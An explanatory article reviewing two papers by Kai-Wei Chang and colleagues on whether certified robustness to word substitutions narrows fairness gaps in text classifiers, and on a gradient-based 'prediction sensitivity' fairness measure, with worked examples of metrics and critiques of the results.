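# Kai-Wei Chang and Amazon colleagues on whether robustness makes text classifiers fairer

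## Robustness and fairness in text classification

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. It might sort emails into spam and not spam, online comments into toxic and harmless, or short biographies by occupation. A classifier may be brittle, so that replacing one word with a near-synonym changes its answer. It may also be unfair, making more mistakes about some social groups than about others. The two faults seem related, because both may arise when the classifier relies on words that shouldn't matter for the task. Does training a classifier to ignore word substitutions also shrink the gaps in its error rates between groups?

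Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, tested on two datasets whether making text classifiers more robust also makes them fairer. Fairness gaps narrowed a lot on one dataset and only a little on the other, and the method doesn't guarantee that they will narrow elsewhere. Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, proposed a fairness measure based on how sensitive a prediction is to words carrying gender information.

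Yada Pruksachatkun, Satyapriya Krishna, Jwala Dhamala, Rahul Gupta and Kai-Wei Chang wrote the 2021 paper, which appeared that August in the *Findings* volume of ACL-IJCNLP, a large computational linguistics conference. The same five wrote the 2022 paper with Apurv Verma and presented it at the ACL conference in Dublin. Chang, affiliated with UCLA and Amazon Alexa, is listed last on both papers. In computer science, the last place usually goes to a senior researcher rather than the person who ran the experiments, and the findings belong to all the authors jointly.

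Kai-Wei Chang is an associate professor of computer science, co-director of the DataX AI Technology Center and an Amazon Scholar at Amazon AGI, according to UCLA DataX's profile. Chang's group at UCLA describes its long-term goal on its publications page as "fair, accountable, and robust language processing technology".

### Two earlier lines of work

The 2021 experiment combines two subjects that Chang had already studied separately. One is gender bias in word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, which a program learns from the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. Words with similar meanings end up with similar vectors, and the differences between vectors also carry meaning. For example, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen". *Man is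 to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that comparing vectors this way in an embedding trained on Google News text produces the analogy in its title.

They also found that a single direction in the space of vectors captures much of this bias. Their method removes the gender component from words that are neutral by definition, so that "nurse" is equally far from "he" and "she", but keeps it in words such as "queen" and "father". Pruksachatkun and colleagues used the corrected vectors, under the name HardDebias, as one of the bias-reduction methods they compared with robustness training. In some runs, they also added the earlier paper's gender word pairs to the list of permitted substitutions.

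The other subject is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), which has Chang as last author, describes a program that searches for synonym swaps that change a classifier's answer. One film review in the tests included the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", and the classifier rated the review negative with 78.0% confidence. The program changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The classifier then rated it positive, with 59.8% confidence.

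The attack worked on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Human readers were much harder to fool. When 20 volunteers judged 100 altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. Alzantot and colleagues also tried to defend against the attack by adding 1,000 altered reviews to the training data, but this gave no extra protection on new reviews.

To find synonyms, the program looks up a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding that the researchers had adjusted so that neighbours would be true synonyms. The words that may replace a given word form its *substitution set*, and Pruksachatkun and colleagues reused the sets from this attack. The sets were not designed with gender in mind. For example, "girls" and "women" may replace "girl", but "boy" may not. It is therefore not obvious that a classifier that ignores these swaps would be fairer.

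### The two datasets

Jigsaw Toxicity is a collection of about 1.8 million online comments. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues assembled it at Jigsaw, a Google unit, and described it in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). The comments come from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that, according to Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service, shut down in 2017. Wikipedia talk pages, which Krishna and colleagues give as the source, supplied an older dataset. Crowd workers rated every comment for toxicity, roughly defined as being rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the conversation. For about 450,000 comments, they also recorded which identities the comment refers to.

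The harm here is that classifiers wrongly flag harmless text as toxic. Early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man", and Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to the training data. In their Wikipedia comments, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, so the classifier learned to treat the word as a sign of abuse. The newer data have the same skew. Borkan and colleagues report that 8.00% of all comments are toxic, compared with 28.38% of those that refer to homosexual people and 21.29% of those that refer to transgender people.

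In this dataset, "group" means the people a comment is about, since the data do not record who wrote it. The damage depends on what a website does with the classifier's scores. Dixon and colleagues observe that if a site deletes whatever the classifier flags, people who want to write about being gay are disadvantaged, but if moderators read flagged comments before others and then publish them, those comments may appear sooner.

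De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the *Bias in Bios* dataset from 397,340 English biographies in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The first sentence of each biography names the person's occupation, one of 28, and the classifier has to predict it from the remaining text. The researchers took each person's gender from the pronouns, so the data include only men and women. Pruksachatkun and colleagues used a smaller version, with 178,619 biographies for training and 91,917 for testing.

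Recruiters who search the web for candidates could use such a classifier, and its errors could then cause people to miss out on job offers. The simplest classifier that De-Arteaga and colleagues built recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter relying on it would start from a pool with a higher share of men than the surgeons in the data. Deleting first names and gendered pronouns narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

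### Definitions

A *protected attribute* is a trait, such as gender or sexual orientation, on which a decision should not depend. The 2021 paper's definition of robustness does not mention such traits. A classifier has *word-substitution robustness* on a text if no permitted word replacement, alone or combined with others, changes its prediction. For example, if the permitted replacements include "waiter" for "waitress" and "problems" for "qualms", a classifier that is robust on "The waitress talked to the customer about their qualms" must give the same label to "The waiter talked to the customer about their problems".

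Testing every combination of substitutes quickly becomes impractical. If ten words in a sentence have eight substitutes each, the sentence has 9 to the power of 10, or about 3.5 billion, versions. *Certified robustness* instead provides a guarantee, exact or statistical, that none of these versions changes the prediction. *Certified robust accuracy* (CRA) is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly with such a guarantee. If it labels 80 of 100 comments correctly and the guarantee holds for 60 of those 80, CRA is 0.60.

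Most fairness definitions in this literature compare groups using two rates. For a toxicity filter, the true positive rate is the share of toxic comments it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless comments it flags.

*Equality of opportunity* requires equal true positive rates across groups. If Y is the true label, Ŷ the predicted label and A the protected attribute, the condition for two groups is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1). The surgeon classifier violates this condition because its true positive rate is 71% for men and 54.5% for women. Pruksachatkun and colleagues chose this standard for Bias in Bios because candidates care whether software matches them with suitable jobs.

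*Equalized odds* requires equal false positive rates as well. A filter that catches 80% of toxic comments about every group, but flags 5% of harmless comments about straight people and 20% of harmless comments about gay people, satisfies equality of opportunity but not equalized odds. Equalized odds is the standard for the Jigsaw data, where both missed abuse and wrongful flagging do harm.

*Statistical parity*, also known as demographic parity, ignores the true labels and requires the classifier to give the positive label equally often to each group. A filter that flagged 10% of comments about gay people would also have to flag 10% of comments about straight people, however many of each were toxic. On the Jigsaw data, a filter that made no mistakes would satisfy equalized odds but fail statistical parity, because the share of toxic comments differs from group to group.

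*Individual fairness* compares pairs of people rather than groups, and requires that similar people get similar predictions. Krishna and colleagues use a version by computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and co-authors, in which the difference between two predictions may be at most a constant L times the difference between the two inputs. Two biographies that differ only by one year of experience should then get almost the same probabilities for each occupation. The definition's usefulness depends on how well the difference between two people is measured, and there is no agreed way to measure it for texts.

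*Counterfactual token fairness* requires that a prediction stay the same when someone swaps the identity words in a text. For example, a classifier should predict the same occupation for "She practices dentistry" and "He practices dentistry." De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their three classifiers. When they removed first names and swapped the gendered words, the predicted occupation changed for 5.5%, 12.2% and 4.6% of biographies. They warn that the test does not show what the classifier would predict if the person really were of the other gender, because other things in the biography would then differ too.

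Counterfactual token fairness and word-substitution robustness both require a classifier's prediction for a text to stay the same when certain words are swapped. They differ only in which swaps they cover, and this similarity is the reason to expect robustness training to improve fairness. Equality of opportunity and equalized odds, however, compare groups' error rates across many different texts. A classifier can pass every swap test and still recognise a smaller share of female surgeons than of male surgeons, for instance because the women describe their work differently.

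### How the 2021 paper scores the gaps

Real classifiers never satisfy equalized odds exactly, so Pruksachatkun and colleagues measure how far they fall short. The true positive equality difference (TPED) is the sum of the absolute differences between each group's true positive rate and the overall rate. The false positive equality difference (FPED) is the same sum for false positive rates. The idea goes back to Dixon and colleagues, who used false negative rates instead of true positive rates. The result is the same because the two rates add up to 1.

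Suppose that a toxicity filter has these rates:

| | Overall | Group A | Group B | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 (TPED) |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 (FPED) |

The combined score, EOdds, is the sum of TPED and FPED. A score of zero means that equalized odds holds. In the example, EOdds is 0.42. The classifier misses more abuse and flags more harmless comments for group B than for group A, but the combined score doesn't show that group B is worse off on both. For Bias in Bios, the researchers report only TPED.

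A bigger weakness of EOdds is that a useless classifier can get a perfect 0. If a classifier never flags anything, its true and false positive rates are 0 for every group, so there are no gaps to measure. Pruksachatkun and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a true positive rate of 0.0 for every group still yields a TPED of 0. Such a classifier can also score well on CRA. Where 8% of comments are toxic, a filter that labels every comment harmless is right 92% of the time, and no substitution can change its output, so its CRA is 0.92.

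The 2021 paper also reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A filter that gives every comment the same score would have an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance. But AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks comments, not on the cut-off above which it flags them. A filter could rank comments well but score them all below the cut-off, which would give it a high AUC and an EOdds of zero. A reader needs the true positive rates to rule this out.

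The sums also can't be compared across datasets. If every group's true positive rate differs from the overall rate by 0.05, TPED is 0.10 with two groups and 0.40 with eight, though no group is worse off. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) criticise FPED and its false negative counterpart for this reason in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*. Because these metrics don't divide by the number of groups, scores over different numbers of groups are "incomparable" and can look misleadingly high. Chang and his Amazon colleagues use two groups for Bias in Bios, but for Jigsaw they use four gender categories and several sexual orientations, and add a second sum to the score. A higher score on Jigsaw is therefore not evidence that the toxicity classifier is less fair than the Bias in Bios classifier.

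Small groups make the Jigsaw score noisy as well. Borkan and colleagues count 2,499 comments that refer to transgender people in the whole collection. If the 97,320 test comments in the 2021 experiment have the same mix, about 135 of them refer to transgender people, and about 29 of those are toxic. Classifying just one of those toxic comments differently would then change the group's true positive rate by over three percentage points. Chance errors in different groups cannot cancel out, because TPED ignores the sign of each group's difference.

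## The 2021 experiment on training for robustness

Pruksachatkun and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a classifier taught to ignore word swaps might also ignore words that reveal a protected attribute. In their example, "She is a good singer" and "He is a good singer" should get the same sentiment label.

However, the standard substitution sets contain no gender swaps, such as "boy" for "girl", so the researchers relied on a less direct argument. They argued that robustness training would make the classifier more reliable on texts about under-represented groups and so shrink the gaps in error rates. They did not explain why those texts would benefit more than others, which would have to happen for the gaps to shrink.

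They used interval bound propagation (IBP) to train a CNN, a small neural network that reads three words at a time, and SAFER to train BERT, a much larger language model from Google.

### Interval bound propagation

IBP trains a classifier against the worst result that any combination of permitted substitutions could produce. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) adapted it from computer vision to text in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Half of the film reviews in their tests had at least 10³¹ permitted versions, and IBP calculates limits that hold for all of them.

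Suppose word vectors have only two numbers, and a word and its two substitutes have the vectors (1, 3), (2, 1) and (0, 2). The first number lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 1 and 3. These ranges form a box that contains all three words. If a unit in the network computes twice the first number minus the second, its output for any point in the box lies between −3 and 3. Each layer computes new ranges from those of the layer before, and the last layer gives a range for the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. If the prediction is correct even at the highest loss in that range, no permitted substitution can make it wrong.

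The ranges are safe but often too wide. In the example, the three words really produce −1, 3 and −2, so the lowest true value is −2 and not −3. This slack can build up from layer to layer. Training reduces it, because the classifier learns to minimise the upper limit along with the ordinary loss:

(1 − λ) · f(x, θ) + λ · u(x, θ)

Here f is the ordinary loss on text x for a classifier with parameters θ, u is the upper limit on the loss over all permitted substitutions, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on robustness. Pruksachatkun and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 0.8 over 40 passes through the training data and then trained for another 20 passes on the full robustness objective.

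On film reviews, Jia and colleagues found that an ordinary CNN classified 89% of unaltered texts correctly, but only 7.9% when they attacked it with synonym swaps. The IBP-trained CNN classified 81% correctly without the attack and 75.0% with it, and they could guarantee its answer on 74.2%. The guarantee covers only the test texts and the versions of them made with permitted swaps. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that IBP-trained models remain fragile on slightly different sentences.

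### SAFER

IBP does not work on BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers and become useless, according to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022). *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoided the problem by using only a model's answers, not its internal calculations.

In SAFER, a program replaces words at random in the training texts. To classify a new text, it makes many randomly altered copies, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer. This is *randomized smoothing*. If someone now swaps a word in the original text, the random copies come from a slightly different pool, but the two pools overlap. The share of copies that gets any one label can therefore change by at most some amount q, which depends on the overlap. In the worst case the correct label loses q and its nearest rival gains q, so the answer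 is safe if

g(x, y) − g(x, y′) − 2q > 0

where g is the share of copies that gets a label, y is the correct label and y′ is its nearest rival.

Suppose a text has ten replaceable words, and each word shares 99 of its 100 random replacements with any permitted substitute. Then q is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096, and the correct label needs a lead of more than 0.19. Ye and colleagues add a safety margin because the vote shares are estimated from a sample. The margin is about 0.05 with their 5,000 copies, two labels and a 1% risk of wrongly certifying a text. The guarantee is statistical, and it applies to the vote over the copies, not to a single answer from BERT.

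Pruksachatkun and colleagues let SAFER draw replacements from each word's 100 nearest neighbours. When they say that "boy" may not replace "girl", they are describing the older sets, which have at most eight substitutes per word. They do not report whether the larger sets include any gender swaps. Neither SAFER nor IBP covers added or deleted words. *CERT-ED* (2024) later extended certification to these changes.

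### What the researchers compared

They trained classifiers in five configurations:

- an ordinary classifier, as the baseline
- a classifier with a bias-mitigation method
- a classifier with robustness training
- a classifier with robustness training and gender swaps, such as "he" for "she", added to the substitution sets
- a classifier with both robustness training and a bias-mitigation method

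Chang and his colleagues tried the three bias mitigation methods only on the CNN, so the BERT results do not show whether SAFER does better than those methods.

*Instance weighting* changes how much each training text counts. In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) give each text the weight Q(y) / P(y | z). Q(y) is normally how common the text's label is overall, and P(y | z) is how common that label is among texts with the same identity information. About 8% of Jigsaw comments are toxic, compared with 28% of those about homosexual people, so a toxic comment about homosexual people would get a weight of about 0.3 and a harmless one about 1.3. After weighting, toxicity is no more common in these comments than in others, so the classifier is less likely to learn to treat "gay" as a sign of abuse.

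*HardDebias* replaces the CNN's word vectors with the corrected ones from Bolukbasi and colleagues. They had found the gender direction by comparing ten word pairs, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and extracting what their differences have in common.

*Adversarial debiasing* trains two networks against each other. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), one network predicts the label, and an adversary predicts the protected attribute from that prediction. The first network is trained to predict the label correctly and to make the adversary fail. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so it succeeds only if the prediction contains information about the attribute that the true label does not.

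### Results on Jigsaw Toxicity

Both robustness methods cut the fairness score sharply. Lower is better for EOdds, FPED and TPED, and higher is better for AUC and CRA.

| Classifier | AUC | EOdds | FPED | TPED | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.957 | 0.508 | 0.197 | 0.311 | 0.270 |
| CNN with IBP | 0.913 | 0.184 | 0.005 | 0.179 | 0.934 |
| CNN with IBP and gender swaps | 0.947 | 0.237 | 0.062 | 0.175 | 0.912 |
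| BERT | 0.914 | 0.553 | 0.290 | 0.263 | 0.950 |
| BERT with SAFER | 0.918 | 0.286 | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.967 |
| BERT with SAFER and gender swaps | 0.968 | 0.347 | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.917 |

EOdds fell by 64% with IBP and by 48% with SAFER. IBP made the CNN somewhat worse at ranking comments by toxicity, while BERT ranked them about as well with SAFER as without it.

The bias-mitigation methods barely helped. EOdds was 0.491 with adversarial debiasing, 0.505 with instance weighting and 0.525 with HardDebias, which was slightly worse than the baseline. Pruksachatkun and colleagues write that instance weighting reduced bias more than the other two methods, both alone and combined with IBP, but in their table adversarial debiasing reduced it more when used alone.

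Instance weighting had reduced FPED much more in its original tests. Zhang, Bai and colleagues also trained on Jigsaw comments, and their FPED fell from 3.088 to 0.085. But they measured it on artificial sentences, such as "I am a boy" and "I am a girl", in which only the identity word varies. Real comments about different groups also differ in topic and tone, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

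The BERT results fit poorly with the idea that robustness produced the fairness gains. BERT's CRA was already 0.950 before robustness training, and SAFER raised it by only 0.017, yet EOdds fell by almost half. When gender swaps were included, CRA was lower than for ordinary BERT, perhaps because the guarantee had to cover more substitutions, but EOdds was still much better. Something else about training on randomly altered text may have narrowed the gaps.

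Adding gender swaps made EOdds worse with both methods. The researchers suggest this was because the swaps covered only male and female words, while the score also covers non-binary people and sexual orientation. That could explain why the swaps did not improve the score, but not why they made it worse. With IBP, EOdds worsened entirely because of false positives. FPED rose from 0.005 to 0.062, while TPED improved slightly and AUC recovered most of its loss.

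### Results on Bias in Bios

IBP reduced the occupation classifier's TPED only slightly, from 0.131 to 0.127. With only two groups, the overall true positive rate lies between the rates for men and women, so TPED is the gap between those two rates, which shrank from 13.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Pruksachatkun and colleagues do not explain how they combined the rates for the 28 occupations. The CNN's score on the task itself fell from 0.787 to 0.743.

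All three bias-mitigation methods did better than IBP, with a TPED of 0.106 for HardDebias, 0.114 for adversarial debiasing and 0.118 for instance weighting. They also reduced task performance less. The paper states that IBP beat other bias-mitigation approaches on both datasets, but its figures support this only for Jigsaw.

Adding gender swaps to the robust training made the classifiers fairer on this dataset. With the swaps, TPED fell to 0.104 for IBP. For SAFER, it fell from 0.148 to 0.134 without the swaps and to 0.097 with them. The 0.097 is the lowest TPED on this dataset, although the researchers say the lowest is 0.101, for IBP with HardDebias. The swaps hardly changed general robustness, as CRA rose only from 0.702 to 0.711 with IBP and from 0.726 to 0.733 with SAFER. The larger fairness gain therefore came from training the classifier to treat specific words alike. But the TPED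 of IBP with gender swaps was only 0.002 lower than that of HardDebias, which just replaces the word vectors, and an IBP run on this dataset took 34 hours.

### Does combining the methods work best?

Pruksachatkun and colleagues write in their introduction that training for both robustness and fairness works better than either alone. Their results for the CNN are mixed:

| Bias mitigation | Jigsaw EOdds, without IBP | Jigsaw EOdds, with IBP | Bios TPED, without IBP | Bios TPED, with IBP |
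|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.184 | 0.131 | 0.127 |
| Instance weighting | 0.505 | 0.165 | 0.118 | 0.113 |
| HardDebias | 0.525 | 0.459 | 0.106 | 0.101 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.491 | 0.473 | 0.114 | 0.112 |

On Jigsaw, only the combination of IBP with instance weighting improved on IBP alone, and it lowered AUC further, to 0.889. The other two combinations lost most of IBP's gain. On Bias in Bios, all three combinations beat IBP alone, but adding IBP improved each bias-mitigation method by 0.005 or less, so nearly all of the improvement over the baseline came from the bias mitigation.

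The failed combinations on Jigsaw also bear on the main hypothesis, since they show that a text classifier can evidently be robust to word substitutions and keep large gaps between groups. IBP with HardDebias had a CRA of 0.890, and IBP with adversarial debiasing had 0.901. Both classifiers were far more robust than the ordinary CNN, at 0.270, but only slightly fairer. For the adversarial combination, the researchers continued training the IBP-trained model, which had an FPED of 0.005. The classifier stayed robust, but its FPED rose to 0.192, close to the original 0.197.

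The paper also claims the reverse, that pursuing fairness can improve robustness. For the CNN without IBP, CRA changed as follows:

| Bias mitigation | Jigsaw CRA | Bios CRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.115 |
| Instance weighting | 0.214 | 0.095 |
| HardDebias | 0.404 | 0.070 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.644 | 0.180 |

Only adversarial debiasing improved CRA on both datasets. Instance weighting lowered it on both, and HardDebias raised it on Jigsaw but lowered it on Bias in Bios. The researchers suggest that text length may account for the difference, since the median is 34 words on Jigsaw and 72 on Bias in Bios, and longer texts allow more substitutions. This explains why high CRA is harder to reach on Bias in Bios, but not why HardDebias would lower it below the baseline.

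### Did the classifiers rely less on gender words?

To find out why the gaps narrowed, Pruksachatkun and colleagues used LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction by removing words and recording how the output changes. They counted the gender words among the five most influential words in each Jigsaw comment. The total fell from 37 to 23 with IBP and from 69 to 37 with SAFER. Among the top 50 words in each biography, the total fell from 626 to 500 with IBP and to 429 with SAFER.

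The choice of texts weakens this evidence. For Jigsaw, Chang and colleagues analysed comments that the baseline had wrongly flagged as toxic and the robust model had classified correctly. In such comments, the baseline must have given too much weight to something that the robust model weighted less. Some of the misleading words will be gender words, so their influence could fall in this sample even if the robust model relied on gender just as much overall. It would have been better to use a random sample of comments, or to add those that the baseline got right and the robust model got wrong.

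The counts are also small. The CNN analysis covered 488 comments, so the baseline's 37 gender words can have appeared in at most 37 of them, or 8%. In the rest, no gender word was among the five most influential words, so the robust model must have corrected the mistake for some other reason. Words for sexual orientation, such as "gay", may have played a part, but the paper gives counts only for gender words.

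### Limits of the design

Pruksachatkun and colleagues report a single figure for each configuration, without repeated runs or error bars. Results can differ from run to run because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the texts. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), Baldini, Wei and colleagues retrained language models on Jigsaw and changed only the random seed, which fixes these chance elements. Their equalized-odds measure varied by up to 0.05 in some cases, while accuracy hardly changed. That measure is the larger of two gaps between comments that mention a topic and comments that do not, so it is not directly comparable with EOdds, which adds up gaps over many groups.

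IBP and SAFER lowered EOdds on Jigsaw by 0.324 and 0.267, which is probably too much to be chance alone. But chance could easily account for differences of 0.002 to 0.005 on Bias in Bios, including the whole effect of IBP. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) cites a study of clinical texts in which bias mitigation brought no statistically significant improvement once the researchers allowed for chance variation. By contrast, Zhang, Bai and colleagues averaged ten runs for their own instance-weighting results and tested the Jigsaw differences for significance.

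The researchers' choice of training settings raises another problem. They tried 12 random combinations of learning rate, dropout (how much of the network to switch off at random during training) and number of passes through the data. They kept the combination with the lowest value of FPED + TPED + (1 − CRA) + (1 − task performance) on development data, so the fairness scores helped to select the settings. They also used the same settings across their fairness and robustness experiments, and for BERT they list only those for SAFER. If ordinary BERT ran with settings chosen for SAFER, it may have been at a disadvantage, which might explain why its AUC on Jigsaw, 0.914, was lower than the much smaller CNN's.

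The selection rule could also favour a classifier that flags few comments, since such a classifier can score well on both EOdds and CRA. Task performance is meant to balance this, but on Jigsaw the measure is AUC, which does not depend on the cut-off for flagging.

The gaps on Jigsaw may therefore have closed partly because the robust classifiers flagged fewer comments of every kind. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for narrowing gaps by making better-off groups worse off. Flagging fewer harmless comments would benefit the people who write them, but the classifier would also miss more abuse. IBP's FPED of 0.005 is what one would expect from a classifier that rarely flags harmless comments about any group, though a classifier with equal but higher false positive rates would get the same score.

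The published figures rule out only the extreme case, in which the classifier flags nothing. If 8% of the test comments were toxic, flagging nothing would give a CRA of 0.92. IBP's CRA was 0.934, so the classifier must have caught at least 17.5% of the toxic comments. It may have caught far more, but the paper gives no true or false positive rates, either overall or by group. Pruksachatkun and colleagues have released code, and rerunning it to measure those rates could settle the question.

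## The 2022 measure of how far predictions depend on gender

Fairness scores such as TPED require the true label of every text, which a website doesn't have for new comments. They also describe whole groups, so they can't be used to identify a single suspect prediction. Krishna and colleagues wanted a measure that avoids both problems and matches people's judgements of bias, which researchers had seldom compared with fairness metrics.

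A test of counterfactual token fairness needs no true labels either, and it works on single texts. But it swaps only the words on a list of gendered words, which will probably leave out "volleyball" or "softball", though these may also hint at a person's gender. The new measure, *accumulated prediction sensitivity* or P, uses the rate at which a classifier's output changes when its input changes very slightly, so it requires no swaps.

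### Earlier work on prediction sensitivity

The idea comes from Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*. They worked with tables of data in which gender is one of the columns. Their measure, prediction sensitivity, is the absolute value of the derivative of the model's output F with respect to the protected attribute a:

|∂F/∂a|

If this is 0.3, then changing a by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.003.

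Maughan and Near trained a small network on the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They then discarded every prediction whose sensitivity to gender exceeded a threshold. As they lowered the threshold, the remaining predictions scored better on two group fairness metrics.

However, "relationship", which has values such as "husband" and "wife", had a higher average sensitivity than gender or any other feature. A model that ignored the gender column but inferred gender from this one would have a prediction sensitivity of zero. Ngong, Maughan and Near (2020) acknowledged this problem in *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning* and added that the method does not work on text, which has no gender column.

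In *Prediction Sensitivity*, dated February 2022, Maughan, Ngong and Near trained a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other features, and used its derivatives to decide how much each feature should count. Krishna and colleagues presented nearly the same solution three months later. Both papers call the second model a *protected status model* (PSM). Maughan and colleagues tested the method on tables of data, while Krishna and colleagues applied it to text and compared the results with human judgements.

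### How P works

The formula is

P = wᵀ J v

J is a table of sensitivities, with one row for each class the classifier can choose and one column for each input feature. Each entry is the absolute value of a derivative, which measures how fast the class's probability changes as the feature changes. The vector w contains a weight for each class, and v contains a weight for each feature. The weights in each vector are non-negative and add up to 1, so P is a weighted average of the entries in J.

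Krishna and colleagues weight all classes equally, but suggest that a developer could give more weight to classes where errors are serious, such as malignant diseases. With two classes, such as toxic and harmless, the weighting makes no difference, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and so always change by equal amounts.

The choice of v matters much more. Take the text "she practises dentistry", and suppose that each word is a single number and that the sensitivities, averaged over the classes, are 0.30 for "she", 0.05 for "practises" and 0.40 for "dentistry". Now suppose that a second classifier has the same sensitivities except for "she", where it has only 0.02. P then depends on the weights as follows:

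| Weights in v | First classifier ("she" = 0.30) | Second classifier ("she" = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.157 |
| All weight on "she" | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| PSM weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.285 | 0.061 |

The second classifier hardly responds to "she", but with equal weights its P is still more than half of the first classifier's, because the average is dominated by "dentistry", which an occupation classifier ought to respond to. With all the weight on "she", P falls by a factor of 15. The PSM weights give a result in between, since they leave some weight on the other words.

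In a real classifier, each word is a vector of many numbers, and J has a column for each number. Krishna and colleagues tried two ways of setting v. One puts equal weight on every word in Bolukbasi and colleagues' list of gendered words, and none on other words. The other uses a PSM, which they trained to predict gender from the same texts, and gives a word a high weight if the PSM's output is sensitive to it. In their examples, "she", "her" and "woman" got high weights from the PSM, but so did "social", "architecture" and "cheated".

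A PSM can therefore detect hints that no word list contains, but it can't distinguish legitimate uses of them from unfair ones. An occupation classifier should use "architecture" to identify architects, but if the word also predicts gender in the data, P rises even though the classifier may be doing nothing unfair. Maughan and colleagues accept that their own version can raise such false alarms. They argue that it won't miss unfair predictions as long as the second model captures the correlations with the protected attribute and the derivatives are well behaved.

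A PSM can be highly accurate without having captured those correlations. The PSM for Bias in Bios predicted gender correctly for 98.79% of texts, but the gender labels in that dataset come from pronouns, so a model could do almost as well by reading only "he" and "she". For Jigsaw, the paper gives an overall accuracy of 95.39%, with 95.92% for men and 96.22% for women. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the overall accuracy must fall between those for men and women.

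### The link to statistical parity

Krishna and colleagues present P as consistent with group fairness, individual fairness and human perceptions of fairness. They support the claims about group and individual fairness with theorems.

By Theorem 1, P is zero if a classifier satisfies statistical parity and v puts weight only on protected features. The proof is that if the output doesn't depend on the protected features, its derivatives with respect to them are zero, and so is their weighted average.

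But in the theorem, statistical parity means that the output stays the same when only the protected feature changes. That is much closer to counterfactual token fairness than to the usual definition, which compares groups' rates. Krishna and colleagues cite *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) for the concept, but that paper uses the usual definition.

Neither definition implies the other. Suppose an employer's software scores men higher on average, and the employer adds a bonus to women's scores until both groups are hired at the same rate. The software now satisfies parity in the usual sense, but its output depends on gender, so P is above zero.

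The reverse case appears in the paper's own appendix. Krishna and colleagues invented a hiring dataset with three features: years of education, which range evenly from 0 to 10; hair length, which averages 2 for men and 10 for women; and gender. Their classifier ignores gender but uses hair length:

f = σ((education − 5) + (hair length − 6))

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the employer hires anyone who scores above 0.5. With the distributions in the appendix, the employer would hire about 82% of women and 18% of men. Yet if v puts all its weight on gender, P is exactly zero.

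To account for proxies, Krishna and colleagues estimate how each of the other features changes with gender and multiply that by the classifier's sensitivity to the feature. They estimated 7.98 for hair length and 0.01 for education, though the appendix lists these in the wrong order. With this correction, P is no longer zero. The method works if the developer has gender labels and thinks to check for proxies, but Theorem 1 itself does not protect against them.

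The same classifier shows another weakness of P, which comes from using derivatives. An applicant with eight years of education and a hair length of 10 scores 0.999 and gets the job. With a hair length of 2, the male average, she would score 0.27 and be rejected. Her hair length decides the outcome, but her P is only about 0.007 even after the correction, because σ is almost flat near 1 and a tiny change in hair length barely affects her score. For an applicant on the borderline, P is about 2. Ngong and colleagues had warned that sensitivity may be low at one point and high nearby. They proposed adding random noise to the input many times and taking the highest sensitivity found, but P does not include this step.

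### The link to individual fairness

Under Theorem 2, P is at most L for classifiers trained to meet the individual fairness condition with the constant L, known as a *Lipschitz condition*. A small change in the input can then change the output by at most L times the size of that change, so every entry in J is at most L, and so is any weighted average of the entries.

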